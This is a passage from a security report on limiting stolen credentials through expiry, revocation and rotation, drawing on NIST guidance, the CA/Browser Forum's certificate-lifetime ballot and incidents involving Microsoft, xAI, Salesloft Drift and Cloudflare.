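With a 21-day delay, cutting the lifetime from a year to 90 days shortens the window by only 3.6 days, though the owner must replace the key about four times as often. The owner would still discover 77% of thefts before the key expired. Cutting the lifetime from 90 days to seven shortens the window by another 13 days, because the key then expires before the owner discovers the theft in 85% of cases. With a one-day lifetime, that share rises to 98%.

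Expiry therefore makes a large difference only when the lifetime is shorter than the detection delay. If the lifetime is much shorter, the window is about half the lifetime, and faster detection hardly changes it. If the lifetime is much longer, the window is close to the detection delay, and the owner would gain more from better monitoring than from a shorter lifetime. A 90-day limit does almost nothing for an owner who usually notices a theft within a day, but it helps a great deal if the owner would take a year to notice.

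Owners rarely know their detection delay in advance, which is another reason for short lifetimes. A one-day credential gives a window of 9 to 12 hours in every column of the table, while the window for a 90-day credential ranges from one day to six weeks.

### Where the assumptions fail

Thefts may not happen at random moments. A developer may create a key and publish it by mistake the same afternoon, leaving a thief nearly the key's whole lifetime to use it. For a theft immediately after issue, the expected window is T(1 − e^(−L/T)). With a 21-day delay, that is 20.7 days for a 90-day key, 6 days for a seven-day key and 23 hours for a one-day key. Early renewal also lengthens the window, but by less. If software replaces each credential after two-thirds of its lifetime and leaves the old one valid, a thief who copies the current credential has two-thirds of a lifetime left on average, not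 half. These effects at worst double the window, so the general lesson still holds.

Detection delays are also more uneven than the model assumes, which makes expiry more useful than the formula suggests. Some thefts appear on the next day's bill, and others go unnoticed for years. Suppose half of all thefts have an average delay of one day and the other half an average of 41 days. The mean is still 21 days, but a 90-day limit now gives an expected window of 12.7 days instead of 16.2, because expiry mostly cuts short the thefts that would have lasted longest. A short lifetime also limits the extra delay when the owner is slow to revoke a credential after discovering the theft.

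A thief who remains on the machine is a more serious problem. Token Security's *Why Short-Lived Credentials Alone Don’t Solve Token Abuse* (2026) describes a program that requests a new token every ten minutes. An attacker who takes over the program's container, the isolated environment in which it runs, can extract the service account's credentials and request tokens too. These requests look normal on the platform. Token Security is a vendor and offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. The ten-minute lifetime does not limit the attacker's access, which lasts until someone removes the attacker and revokes the stolen credentials.

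Even so, a short lifetime can force a thief to keep returning to the machine for new credentials. The attacker in the METR incident kept using the stolen key long after the exposed machine was closed off. If the machine had held only one-hour tokens, and nothing that could obtain more from elsewhere, the attacker would have lost access within an hour of the machine being closed off, and the misuse would have lasted days rather than weeks.

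An automated thief may need only minutes. Token Security points out that ten minutes is enough to copy sensitive data, install a backdoor or create new identities. In the Docker experiment, the fastest thief tried a decoy AWS key within eight seconds. Suppose a thief steals a one-hour token that can read one terabyte of model weights. At ten gigabits a second, copying the weights takes about 13 minutes. A token stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has more than 13 minutes left in 78% of cases, so the one-hour limit would usually fail to prevent the theft.

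Expiry works much better when the harm grows with time, as it does with stolen computing. At the daily rate of the METR theft, a 90-day key with a 21-day detection delay would cost its owner about $460,000 on average, and a one-day key about $14,000. When a thief can copy the data in one go, limiting what each credential can read helps the owner more than expiry does.

### The case against forced password changes

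For decades, many organizations made employees change their passwords every month or every few months, so that anyone who had stolen a password would lose access at the next change. Research now largely counts against this practice, and some engineers cite that research as a reason not to put time limits on keys.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether changing a password locks out a thief who has the old one. The University of North Carolina required a new password every three months and barred users from reusing one for a year. The researchers obtained 51,141 password hashes, the scrambled form in which a server stores passwords, from 10,374 closed accounts, and worked out 31,075 of the passwords. The main analysis covered the 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password other than the last.

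For each account, the researchers picked a known password and a later one at random and had a program try to turn the first into the second. The program made the kinds of small changes people make, such as replacing "tar!heel1" with "tar!heel2" or moving the digits from the end to the front, and it could combine up to three of them. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to train it on which changes to try first, then tested it on the rest.

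The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. These figures apply to a thief who can make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen encrypted file. A website usually locks an account after a few wrong guesses, but a smaller set of alterations still succeeded in 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had altered an old password in this way before, the success rate with unlimited guesses was 63%.

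Users with stronger passwords were not reliably safer. Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into five groups by estimated password strength. The program succeeded on 54% of accounts in the weakest group, 22% in the next, and 40% to 44% in the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have worked to create one good password may be unwilling to do so again three months later.

These rates may be somewhat high because the study left out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not work out. If the program had failed on every excluded account, its success rate would have been about 31% instead of 41%. Forced changes did lock the thief out of the remaining accounts, so they work to some extent. But they work far less well than intended, and they inconvenience every user.

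Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) found in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* that expiry brings at best a minor advantage against attackers who guess passwords. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password exactly once in a year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it. If the owner picks a new random password at the start of each of k equal periods, the attacker can try only 1/k of the possibilities in each period, and the chance of success over the year is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. That chance is 68% with quarterly changes and never falls below 63%, however often the owner changes the password.

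NIST's rules now reflect this research. They forbid services from requiring periodic password changes, which the previous edition only advised against (Temoshok et al.). A service must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

### Whether the objections apply to machine-made keys

The finding about predictable changes does not apply to keys that software creates. People alter an old password because they have to remember the new one, but a program draws each API key from a random number generator. The old key therefore contains no clue to the next, and the attack that Zhang and colleagues used would fail. Weariness with frequent changes doesn't lead to weaker keys either, because people don't choose them.

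The objection about guessing applies even more strongly to keys than to passwords. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possible value of a key with 128 random bits. Replacing such a key every month doesn't help against guessing, so an expiry date is useful only because it stops stolen copies from working.

Expiry also burdens people who have to replace keys by hand. An engineer who creates a new key every 90 days must paste it into each program that uses it, and may leave copies in chat messages, notes and old configuration files. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) warns that changing keys more often can increase the risk of exposure when people distribute them manually, and that fewer, well-controlled changes may be safer. Software that fetches each new credential automatically avoids most of this risk.

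An expiry date on a key or a password does not stop a thief who does all the damage on the first day. The usual intervals, such as 90 days, are also too long for both, because organizations detect many thefts sooner than that. A rule that engineers must replace API keys by hand every 90 days therefore has most of the faults of the old password rules. A one-hour token that software renews automatically has few of these faults, but a thief who acts quickly or stays on the machine can still exploit it.

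### Cryptoperiods

NIST has banned periodic password changes but still recommends time limits for cryptographic keys. A key's cryptoperiod, in NIST's terms, is the time during which legitimate users may use it. NIST's most recent proposals on cryptoperiods are in its draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (NIST, 2025), on which it took comments until February 5, 2026. The previous edition (Barker, 2020) stays in force until NIST completes the revision.

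A cryptoperiod limits how much data a thief can read with one stolen key, how long attackers have to break into the system that holds the key, and how much encrypted material they can collect for a mathematical attack. For some keys, NIST measures the period by the amount of data instead of by time. A key that encrypts stored files might protect only one file or one section of a disk. If someone compromises a key, its cryptoperiod ends immediately.

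In the draft, NIST suggests one to two years for a private key that proves identity, one to three years for a private key that signs documents, and about a year for a key used to derive other keys. A key that encrypts large volumes of data in a short time should last only a day or a week. The public and private keys of a pair may have different periods. A laboratory that signs its model files, for example, would destroy the private key within about three years but could keep the public key available for several more so that people could still check older files.

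These figures are rough, and NIST expects owners to adjust them. More sensitive information generally calls for a shorter period. Staff turnover and the number of copies of the key also matter, both of them relevant to a cluster where 1,000 machines share one tracker key. A longer period may be reasonable if replacing the key takes a lot of work, such as when the owner would have to decrypt and re-encrypt a huge database.

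A cryptoperiod of a year or more does little against a theft that the owner soon discovers. With a detection delay of 21 days, the exposure-window formula gives 20.4 days of exposure for a key that lasts two years. NIST still prefers one year to two, because an intruder is more likely to reach the key at some point in two years than in one. The limit is most useful when nobody ever discovers the intrusion. NIST meant this limit for cryptographic keys and treats passwords separately. An API key that a program sends with each request is closer to a password, so "one to two years" is a poor guide to how long it should last.

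### Web certificates: from 398 days to 47

The largest current experiment with shorter lifetimes involves the certificates of public web servers, including those through which AI companies offer their models. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime. Its first rules allowed 60 months. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), adopted in April, will reduce the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 issuers voted for it, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against it.

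The dates in the table come from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. The last column gives half the maximum lifetime, which is the average exposure window if a thief steals the certificate's private key at a random moment and revocation never takes effect.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average window without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
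| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column is realistic because browsers often fail to learn that an issuer has revoked a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum considers the services that report revocations too slow and unreliable to protect people at internet scale, whereas browsers enforce end dates very reliably. If revocation worked perfectly and owners discovered thefts after 21 days on average, cutting the time limit from 398 days to 47 would shorten the expected window only from 19.9 days to 12.6. The case for 47 days therefore depends heavily on revocation working poorly.

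The Forum also wants to keep certificates accurate. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue, such as who controlled a web address, but the owner may later sell the address, or a former hosting company may still have the private key. For the same reason, the ballot reduces how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the address, from 398 days to 10. The limit is now 200 days, as CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July in a proposal to remove outdated 398-day figures from its separate rules for one class of certificate. Shorter lifetimes would also let the whole web move to new cryptography sooner if researchers found a weakness in current methods.

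The 47-day maximum leaves a margin for automatic renewal. Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, explained that the original proposal was 45 days. With a maximum of 47, an issuer can offer 45-day certificates without coming too close to the limit, and a customer who renews after two-thirds of the lifetime does so every 30 days. Each certificate then needs about 12 renewals a year instead of one. Few companies will want to do this by hand, since a server whose certificate has expired cannot make normal secure connections. On this schedule, a thief who copies the current private key has an average of 30 days left on the certificate, somewhat more than the 23.5 in the table.

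The schedule covers only servers that people reach over the public internet. A laboratory that issues its own certificates to machines inside a cluster can choose any lifetime. In both settings, a shorter certificate lifetime limits the use of a stolen private key only if the owner creates a new key pair at renewal. NIST notes that a renewed certificate may contain the same public key as the old one. A thief with the matching private key can then use the new certificate too, because the server sends a copy of it to everyone who connects. NIST's draft therefore requires that successive certificates for one public key never extend beyond that key's cryptoperiod. With a cryptoperiod of one to two years, however, the thief could still use the key through a dozen or more 47-day certificates.

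## Revocation: cancelling a credential before it expires

When an owner discovers that a credential has been stolen, the owner or the issuer can revoke it before it expires, often with one click. However, the thief keeps access to each service until the revocation reaches that service. This can take anywhere from less than a second to several weeks, depending on the kind of credential, and for a few kinds it never happens.

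### Checking with the issuer

An API key is only a random string, so when a request arrives, the service has to look up the key's record in its database to find the account, permissions and status. Revoking the key changes the record, and the service rejects the next request that uses it. Large services keep copies of the database in several places, so a stolen key may still work on a server that has not yet received the change.

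Programs can also cancel their own tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for this. The program sends the token and its own login details to the issuer's revocation address. The issuer checks those details, confirms that it issued the token to that program, disables the token and replies with the code 200. It sends the same reply if the token was already invalid, because the program has nothing left to do. The standard calls for the token to stop working immediately, but it notes that some servers may receive the change later than others and sets no maximum delay.

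Many programs send an access token with each request and use a longer-lasting refresh token to obtain new access tokens. The standard requires issuers to let programs revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they do the same for access tokens. If an issuer cancels only the refresh token, a thief cannot obtain new access tokens but can use the current one until it expires.

The service that receives a token often belongs to a different company from the issuer and cannot read the issuer's database. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how such a service can check a token by sending it to the issuer. The issuer checks whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether it is meant for that service. It then replies that the token is active or inactive, but should not explain why a token is inactive. The service has to log in before it can submit a token, since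 otherwise an attacker could submit guesses until one proved valid.

Services may cache these replies and reuse them for a while. Suppose a storage service caches each reply for five minutes, and an owner revokes a one-hour token ten minutes after issue. In the worst case, the service received its last reply just before the revocation and accepts the token for another five minutes. If the service instead checks only the token's signature and dates, it accepts the token for the remaining 50 minutes. At ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy 375 gigabytes in five minutes and 3.75 terabytes in 50, so only the cached check would prevent the theft of a complete one-terabyte model.

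A cached reply does not extend a token's life, because Richer forbids services from using a reply after the expiry time it contains. A token with three minutes left works for at most three more minutes under either method.

Caching greatly reduces the number of queries to the issuer. If 1,000 machines each make ten requests a second, a service without a cache must query the issuer 10,000 times a second. With a five-minute cache, it makes about three queries a second. Richer leaves the cache period to the designers of each service and notes that highly sensitive services can go without a cache. A laboratory could reasonably skip the cache for the store that holds its model weights, because requests there are few and each one is important.

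### Revocation lists and status replies for certificates

A certificate carries its own proof of validity, so browsers and other programs can check it without contacting the issuer. To cancel one, the issuer adds its serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of all its revoked certificates that have not yet expired. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a program downloads the list from the address given in the certificate, verifies the list's signature and date, and searches for the serial number.

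Each list also gives the date by which the next one will appear, and a program may keep using the old list until then. *Revocation* (Huston, 2026) examines a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates. It contained 1,562 serial numbers, was dated April 22, 2026, and remained valid until May 1. A program that downloaded it just before a revocation could therefore accept the revoked certificate for up to nine days.

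Browsers generally do not download these lists when opening a page, because it takes too long. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was meant to avoid this by letting a browser check a single certificate with the issuer, which sends a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Despite its name, the protocol does not give live status. Huston's example reply was valid for seven days, so a browser that had stored a "good" reply could rely on it for up to a week after the certificate was revoked.

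The protocol also showed the issuer which sites people visited and when, and required it to answer an enormous number of queries. Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion a month at the start of 2025 and shut the service down that August. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the reply and sends it with its certificate, which removes the extra query and keeps visitors' habits private. But someone who steals a site's private key can still send the last "good" reply until it expires.

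Chrome stopped making OCSP queries in 2012. Google instead collects revocations from the issuers' lists and sends a selection to every copy of the browser. *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, reports that a quick search found 4.2 million revoked certificates. Listing them all would have taken up 39 megabytes in every browser, and Langley expected this to grow to about 300 megabytes within five years. Most revocations are administrative, such as when a site changes its certificate, so Google tried to include only the important ones. When Huston downloaded Chrome's list, it had 1,081 entries, fewer than the single Let's Encrypt list.

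Mozilla, which makes Firefox, developed CRLite to cover far more certificates. It compresses revocation data into a filter that a browser can search without a network connection. Huston reports that this reduced 6.7 gigabytes to 1.3 megabytes. He is unimpressed because the browser still has to wait for the next update, and attackers can now finish their work within hours.

### Pushed notices

With all these methods, a service learns of a revocation only when it next checks. An issuer can also send a notice as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains common standards for signing in, publishes the Shared Signals Framework for this purpose. To receive notices, a company first registers with the issuer. When a user's account or session changes, the issuer sends a signed message, and the company decides what to do. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation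 Profile (CAEP), defines the messages, including one for a revoked session and one for a changed credential.

A revocation notice can arrive within seconds, and the recipient can then refuse even a self-contained token that has most of an hour left. But the recipient must store the notice and compare later requests with it, which is less simple than checking tokens by signature alone. A lost notice is worse than a late one because, as Li and Feigenbaum point out in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, a recipient who never gets it may go on accepting the revoked certificate. Recipients still need an expiry date or a regular check as a backstop.

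The table gives the longest time that a revoked credential can keep working under each method, assuming that the check itself succeeds.

| Method | Longest access after revocation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the issuer's database | Until the change reaches every server | No maximum in the OAuth standard |
| Introspection with a cache | The cache period, or the token's remaining life if shorter | 5 minutes |
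| Signature and dates only | The token's remaining life | 50 minutes |
| Certificate revocation list | Until the stored list goes out of date | 9 days |
| OCSP | Until the stored reply goes out of date | 7 days |
| Pushed notice | Delivery time, or the token's remaining life if the notice is lost | Seconds, or 50 minutes |

### When the check fails

A service that cannot reach the issuer to check for revocation must either accept the credential without the check (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Writers on web certificates call these choices soft-fail and hard-fail.

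Most software that uses OCSP fails open, meaning that it accepts a certificate when the OCSP query gets no answer. This makes the check nearly useless against the most important threat, an attacker who has stolen a website's private key. To use the key, the attacker must get between the visitor and the real site, and from there can often block the OCSP query too. ImperialViolet therefore argues that Chrome's list of revoked certificates, though incomplete, is better than fail-open checking, because the browser already has the list when the attack begins.

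Failing closed stops this attack but makes everyone depend on the issuer's servers. Suppose a storage service that fails closed caches the issuer's replies for five minutes, and the ages of the cached replies are evenly spread. Two minutes into an outage, the service will be refusing about 40% of valid tokens, and after five minutes it will be refusing all of them. If the machines in a training run work in step, a few refusals may stop the whole run. An attacker could also cause an outage deliberately by overloading the issuer.

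When a service can't check whether a credential has been revoked, whether it should accept the credential (fail open) or reject it (fail closed) depends on what the credential protects. If a service that hands out public training data fails open, a thief gains little. A service that holds unreleased weights should fail closed, because a late checkpoint does much less harm than a stolen model. A service can also rely on the last reply confirming that the credential was valid for a limited period, such as 30 minutes. This keeps work going through short outages and adds at most 30 minutes to a thief's access.

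A request to cancel a token can also fail. If the issuer's server is overloaded, it replies with the code 503. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the program that sent the request must then assume that the token still exists, and may try again later. If a clean-up script ignores the reply, the token keeps working while its owner believes it has been cancelled.

### Credentials that nobody can cancel individually

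A non-revocable credential cannot be cancelled individually before it expires, though disabling the key used to issue it may cancel it along with others. Whether a credential is non-revocable depends on both its format and the services that check it.

Self-contained tokens are the most common example of credentials that are hard to revoke. A service that checks only a token's signature and dates cannot tell that the token has been revoked. The issuer can stop using the signing key and tell services to reject its signatures, but this cancels every token signed with that key. If the key signed one token for each of 1,000 machines, stopping one stolen token would also cancel the other 999. Alternatively, each service can keep a list of the identification numbers of revoked tokens. The list stays short because the service can drop each entry once the token expires, but every service has to keep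 its list up to date.

The way to cancel a signed storage link depends on the provider. An owner can cancel an AWS link by cancelling the credential that signed it. Microsoft's Azure cloud calls its links shared access signatures, or SAS tokens, and offers three types. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the most popular type, the account SAS, is the hardest to control. The user's browser signs the link with the storage account's main key, and Azure keeps no record of the link. An administrator therefore cannot list existing links and can cancel one only by replacing the main key, which also cancels every other link signed with it.

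Microsoft (2023) says that SAS tokens also support finer revocation, at the level of a single container of files. This is true of a service SAS, which an owner can tie to a policy stored in Azure. Deleting the policy cancels the links that depend on it. But the owner must set up the policy before sharing the link, and this method does not help with an account SAS that has already leaked. The third type, a user delegation SAS, lasts at most seven days.

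Kubernetes, the cluster manager, accepts client certificates from engineers and programs as proof of identity. Its central server checks that a certificate is unexpired and signed by the cluster's own certificate authority, but it does not consult revocation lists. If a certificate is stolen, an administrator can remove the permissions attached to the name in it. The thief can still authenticate, but can do only what the cluster allows every authenticated user. This does not work for certificates in a built-in superuser group called "system:masters", because Kubernetes grants that group full access regardless of its permission settings. To cancel one of those, the administrator has to replace the certificate authority and issue new certificates to everyone else. Such certificates commonly last a year, so a departing engineer's copy could remain useful for months.

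### Microsoft's storage link

On July 20, 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a storage link on GitHub so that others could download their image-recognition models. The link used an account SAS (shared access signature) that opened the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, when they had meant to share only the models. Anyone with the link could read, change or delete files.

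The private data included backups of two employees' computers. According to Wiz, these contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The storage account was private, and an administrator checking its settings would have seen nothing wrong.

The link was set to expire on October 5, 2021, after about 15 months, which was already a long time. The next day, someone updated the published link with a new expiry date of October 6, 2051, presumably because the researchers wanted the public download to keep working. Azure set no upper limit on the lifetime of such links, so it allowed the 30-year extension.

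Microsoft regularly rescans all its public code repositories, and the scanner found this link. Microsoft says the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive, so nobody acted on it. Wiz found the link while searching for exposed cloud storage and reported it on June 22, 2023. Microsoft cancelled it two days later.

The data was therefore exposed for 1,069 days. The response to the report took only two of them, so even an instant revocation would have made almost no difference. If the researchers had let the link expire in October 2021, the exposure would have lasted 442 days. If they had followed Microsoft's current advice to limit SAS links to an hour or less, a leaked link would have been almost useless, but they would have needed another way to offer a permanent public download. Keeping the public models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends, would have protected the private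 files whatever the expiry date.

Microsoft stresses that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, while Wiz stresses the danger of letting an attacker change files. The models were in a format that can run hidden code when someone loads them, so an attacker could have replaced them and infected people who trusted Microsoft's repository. Neither company reports that anyone did this. Azure records the use of such links only if the owner has switched on logging for the storage account, so after three years it can be impossible to find out who used one.

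Microsoft has since fixed the fault in its scanner. It has also extended the rule it supplies to GitHub for finding Azure links in public code. The rule used to cover only links to particularly sensitive content, such as private keys, but now also covers any link with excessive permissions or lifetime.

### Rivest's case against revocation lists

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that most systems would be better off without revocation lists. Rivest reasoned that the person who relies on a certificate bears the loss if it is out of date, so that person should decide how recent the holder's evidence must be. For example, an electronic lock on a sensitive room may need proof from the past day that the holder still works for the company, which a list published weekly cannot provide.

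Rivest next argued that Alice should obtain the proof, since she can contact the issuer as easily as Bob can and may be able to reuse the proof elsewhere. Bob's server then does less work and does not have to remember anything about Alice between requests. The simplest proof is a newly issued certificate. If the company has dismissed Alice, it will not issue one, so she cannot satisfy Bob. Rivest proposed that each certificate have a period when the issuer guarantees it, followed by a period when it is probably still good. Bob could accept a "probable" certificate when little was at stake.

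New certificates do not protect against stolen keys, because a thief who has Alice's private key can request them in her name. Rivest proposed a separate check for theft. Alice would register her key with an agency that collects reports of compromised keys, and the agency would issue her a recent "certificate of health" stating that it had received no such report. Bob could demand this certificate as well.

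In *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied that the best method depends on the setting, and that lists are sometimes the most efficient. Li and Feigenbaum agreed, giving the example of a company's internal server that checks certificates for thousands of employees and can download one list to use for all of them. A shopper's browser checks only a few certificates from each issuer, so downloading a full list would be wasteful. On this reasoning, a list would also suit a storage service that checks certificates from 1,000 machines in a training cluster.

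Researchers also disagreed about who bears the risk. Li and Feigenbaum report that McDaniel and Rubin argued an online shop often has more to lose than its customers, because card holders have limited liability while the shop could lose its reputation. Barbara Fox and Brian LaMacchia thought the issuer had the most to lose. Li and Feigenbaum sided with Rivest, mainly because only the person who accepts a certificate can enforce a rule about how recent it must be. Under their rule, someone with a recency limit of d accepts a certificate at time t only if the issuer has confirmed it since t − d. A new certificate, a new revocation list or an OCSP reply can each provide that confirmation, so in their view Rivest was wrong to treat lists as a fundamentally different kind of evidence.

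Rivest's strongest point is that fresh proofs fail closed when communication breaks down. If a fresh proof is lost, Bob rejects a good certificate and Alice has a reason to find out why, whereas if a revocation notice is lost, Bob accepts a bad one. Fresh proofs also require the issuer to do much more work, which was a serious objection in 1998. Naor and Nissim (1998), in *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update*, proposed reducing this work by updating all certificates at once with a single common message. Today, software can renew certificates automatically, so the extra work is much less of an obstacle.

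Even Rivest's scheme stops a thief only after somebody notices the theft, because the agency keeps issuing certificates of health for a stolen key until it receives a report. Fresh proofs shorten the time between the report and the key's refusal, but not the time it takes to notice the theft.

### Who notices, who may cancel, and who acts

Strangers find many leaked credentials, as Wiz did with Microsoft's link, but they usually have no right to cancel them. Under the OAuth revocation standard, a server accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token from the issuer. This prevents strangers from disabling other people's tokens by guessing them, but a researcher who finds a live token can only report it and hope the owner or issuer acts.

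Secret-scanning programs speed up revocation by notifying the issuer directly. GitHub searches public code for strings that look like credentials. When it finds one, it alerts the people who run the repository and the company that issued the credential, which can then revoke it. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project by the security researcher Silas Cutler that does the same for the whole internet. Google, OpenAI and Stripe work with the project to receive its reports automatically. Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal had no such system, so researchers had to send emails or use a web portal, which is slow for everyone when there are hundreds of keys to report.

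An issuer may also hesitate to cancel a customer's key because doing so would certainly break the service that depends on it, while a thief might never use the key. AWS told Consumer Reports that it notifies customers and may apply a quarantine policy, which restricts an exposed key without disrupting the customer's systems. This is a sensible compromise if the policy blocks the actions that thieves are most likely to take. But the key remains valid, and the customer still has to replace it.

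Hugging Face goes further for paying customers with an Enterprise organization. It immediately revokes any of their tokens that appear in a public repository or storage bucket on the site. Ayrey explains that this rule did not cover the live Hugging Face tokens in his company's scan, because their owners had no Enterprise plan or because someone else had uploaded them, so the owners had to revoke the tokens themselves.

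Only automatic revocation is fast enough to keep up with automated theft. Thieves tried the decoy AWS keys on Docker Hub sooner than most people would read a warning email. Revoking every exposed key automatically would still be a mistake, because some keys are public on purpose. Cancelling every Google Maps key on a public web page, for example, would have broken the maps on thousands of sites. Hugging Face's rule is safer because there is no legitimate reason to put its write tokens, at least, in a public file.

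A leaked key can keep working for weeks when a warning reaches only one person. In May 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI had published an API key on GitHub. The key gave access to private xAI models, some of which appeared to have been customized for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian's scanner had warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI asked GitGuardian to submit the report through its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and someone removed the repository within hours. xAI had issued the key itself, so it could have revoked it on March 2 if the warning had gone to a team responsible for doing so.

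The thefts from customers of Salesloft Drift, an AI chat service for sales teams, in August 2025 required revocation on a much larger scale. Drift held OAuth tokens for the accounts that customers had connected to it on Salesforce, a platform for customer records, or on Google Workspace. According to Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, attackers stole the tokens and used them to get into the systems of more than 700 organizations. Many of the tokens were months old. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers copied data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce.

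Revoking all the tokens at once meant that nobody had to work out which ones the attackers had used, and 700 organizations did not each have to read a warning and respond. It also cut off every customer who was using Drift legitimately, and they had to reconnect the service. That disruption was minor compared with the risk of leaving the tokens active. But the revocation came 12 days after the attackers started using the tokens, and by then they had copied the data.

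Kolhe, who works for Okta, blames the Drift thefts on tokens that stayed active after they were no longer needed. He writes that 51% of organizations have no formal process for revoking long-lived secrets, and that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are last needed. He gives no method for either figure, and Okta sells products that address the problem. His explanation probably fits only some of the stolen tokens. Many customers were still using Drift, so a company could have promptly revoked every unused token and still had its active Drift token stolen.

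### Copies of the key and copies of the data

When an issuer revokes a key, every copy stops working at once. By September 2025, Cutler's project had recorded 4,700 sightings of exposed OpenAI keys, but only 103 different keys. OpenAI could disable all of those copies by revoking 103 keys, whereas deleting the copies would require finding each one and persuading its host to remove it.

Deleting one copy of a leaked credential does very little. Removing the xAI repository kept new visitors from finding the key there but did not stop anyone who had already copied it. Microsoft acted in a better order, cancelling its storage link on June 24, 2023, and then replacing the address on GitHub on July 7. The old link stayed public for those 13 days but did no harm because it no longer worked.

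Revocation has no effect on data that a thief has already taken. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on other machines without contacting the laboratory. Revocation can still stop further downloads, including those of later versions. The stolen data may also contain other credentials, which stay valid when the owner revokes the one the thief used. The Drift attackers took internal API keys along with business records, and the computer backups exposed by Microsoft's link contained passwords and secret keys. After such a theft, the owner has to work out what data the thief could have read and revoke each credential in it.

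## Rotation: replacing a credential without stopping work

If a laboratory revokes a key that 1,000 machines share, it locks out the machines as well as any thief. Rotation avoids this by giving the machines a new key before the old one stops working. Google Cloud defines rotation as replacing existing keys with new ones and then invalidating the old ones. The new key adds no security while the old one still works, because a thief who copied the old key can keep using it, and the laboratory has two keys to protect instead of one. Every rotation therefore ends with revoking the old key, and the earlier steps make sure that nothing legitimate still depends on it.

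### The two-key procedure

A key can be rotated without interrupting work only if the issuer accepts two keys for one account at the same time. AWS allows each user up to two. *How to Rotate Access Keys for IAM Users* (Ilac) sets out the usual steps for IAM, AWS's system for managing accounts and permissions. Suppose the training run's model store works the same way, and the laboratory wants to replace the key that all 1,000 machines use to save checkpoints.

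1. Issue a second key. An administrator creates it with the same permissions as the first, and both keys now work. If the account already has two keys, because nobody finished the last rotation, the administrator must delete one before starting.
2. Distribute the new key. The administrator puts it where the machines read their settings, and each copy of the training program loads it.
3. Confirm from the store's logs that no machine still uses the first key.
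4. Disable the first key. The store now refuses it, but the administrator can switch it back on.
5. Watch for failed saves, and re-enable the key if a machine turns out to need it.
6. Delete the first key, which nobody can undo.

*How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* explains that AWS records when each key was last used, which helps with the third step. If the run saves a checkpoint every four hours, an hour without any use of the old key does not show that the key is no longer needed. A recent use shows that something still depends on the key, but the time alone does not identify which of the 1,000 machines used it. If 997 machines have switched, the administrator can find the other three if the laboratory keeps a log of the key's identifier and the machine's address for every save.

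Pausing between disabling a key and deleting it is an easy way to find any users who didn't appear in the logs. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* also recommends this pause, and advises customers to delete the key only when they are sure they no longer need it.

### A routine rotation that stopped a storage service

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, caused an outage in its R2 storage service during a routine key rotation. Jones, in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, explains that engineers created a new key at 19:49 UTC and installed it half an hour later. They left a setting out of the command, so the key went to a development copy of the program that handles customers' requests. At 20:37 they removed the old key, the only one the live program had.

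Nothing failed for an hour because the removal took time to spread through the storage system, and then failures built up gradually. For 67 minutes, every attempt to write a file failed, along with about 35% of attempts to read one. The engineers suspected that the new key had not spread properly, so they created another and installed it with the same setting missing. They found the mistake at 22:36 and restored the service nine minutes later. A training run that saved a checkpoint to this system every hour would have missed one or two.

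The engineers had not checked which key the real program was using, and their procedure removed the old key without disabling it first. They suspected the new key early on, so switching the old one back on would probably have shortened the outage, unless that change also took an hour to spread. The watching period also has to be longer than this delay, because engineers who checked for errors for only 30 minutes after the removal would have seen none and thought the rotation had succeeded.

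Cloudflare now logs the last few characters of the ID of the key in use, and staff must match them to the new key before they delete the old one. Staff also rotate keys through a release tool that requires the missing setting, and the written procedure explicitly calls for at least two people.

### Unknown users, old copies and programs that never reread the key

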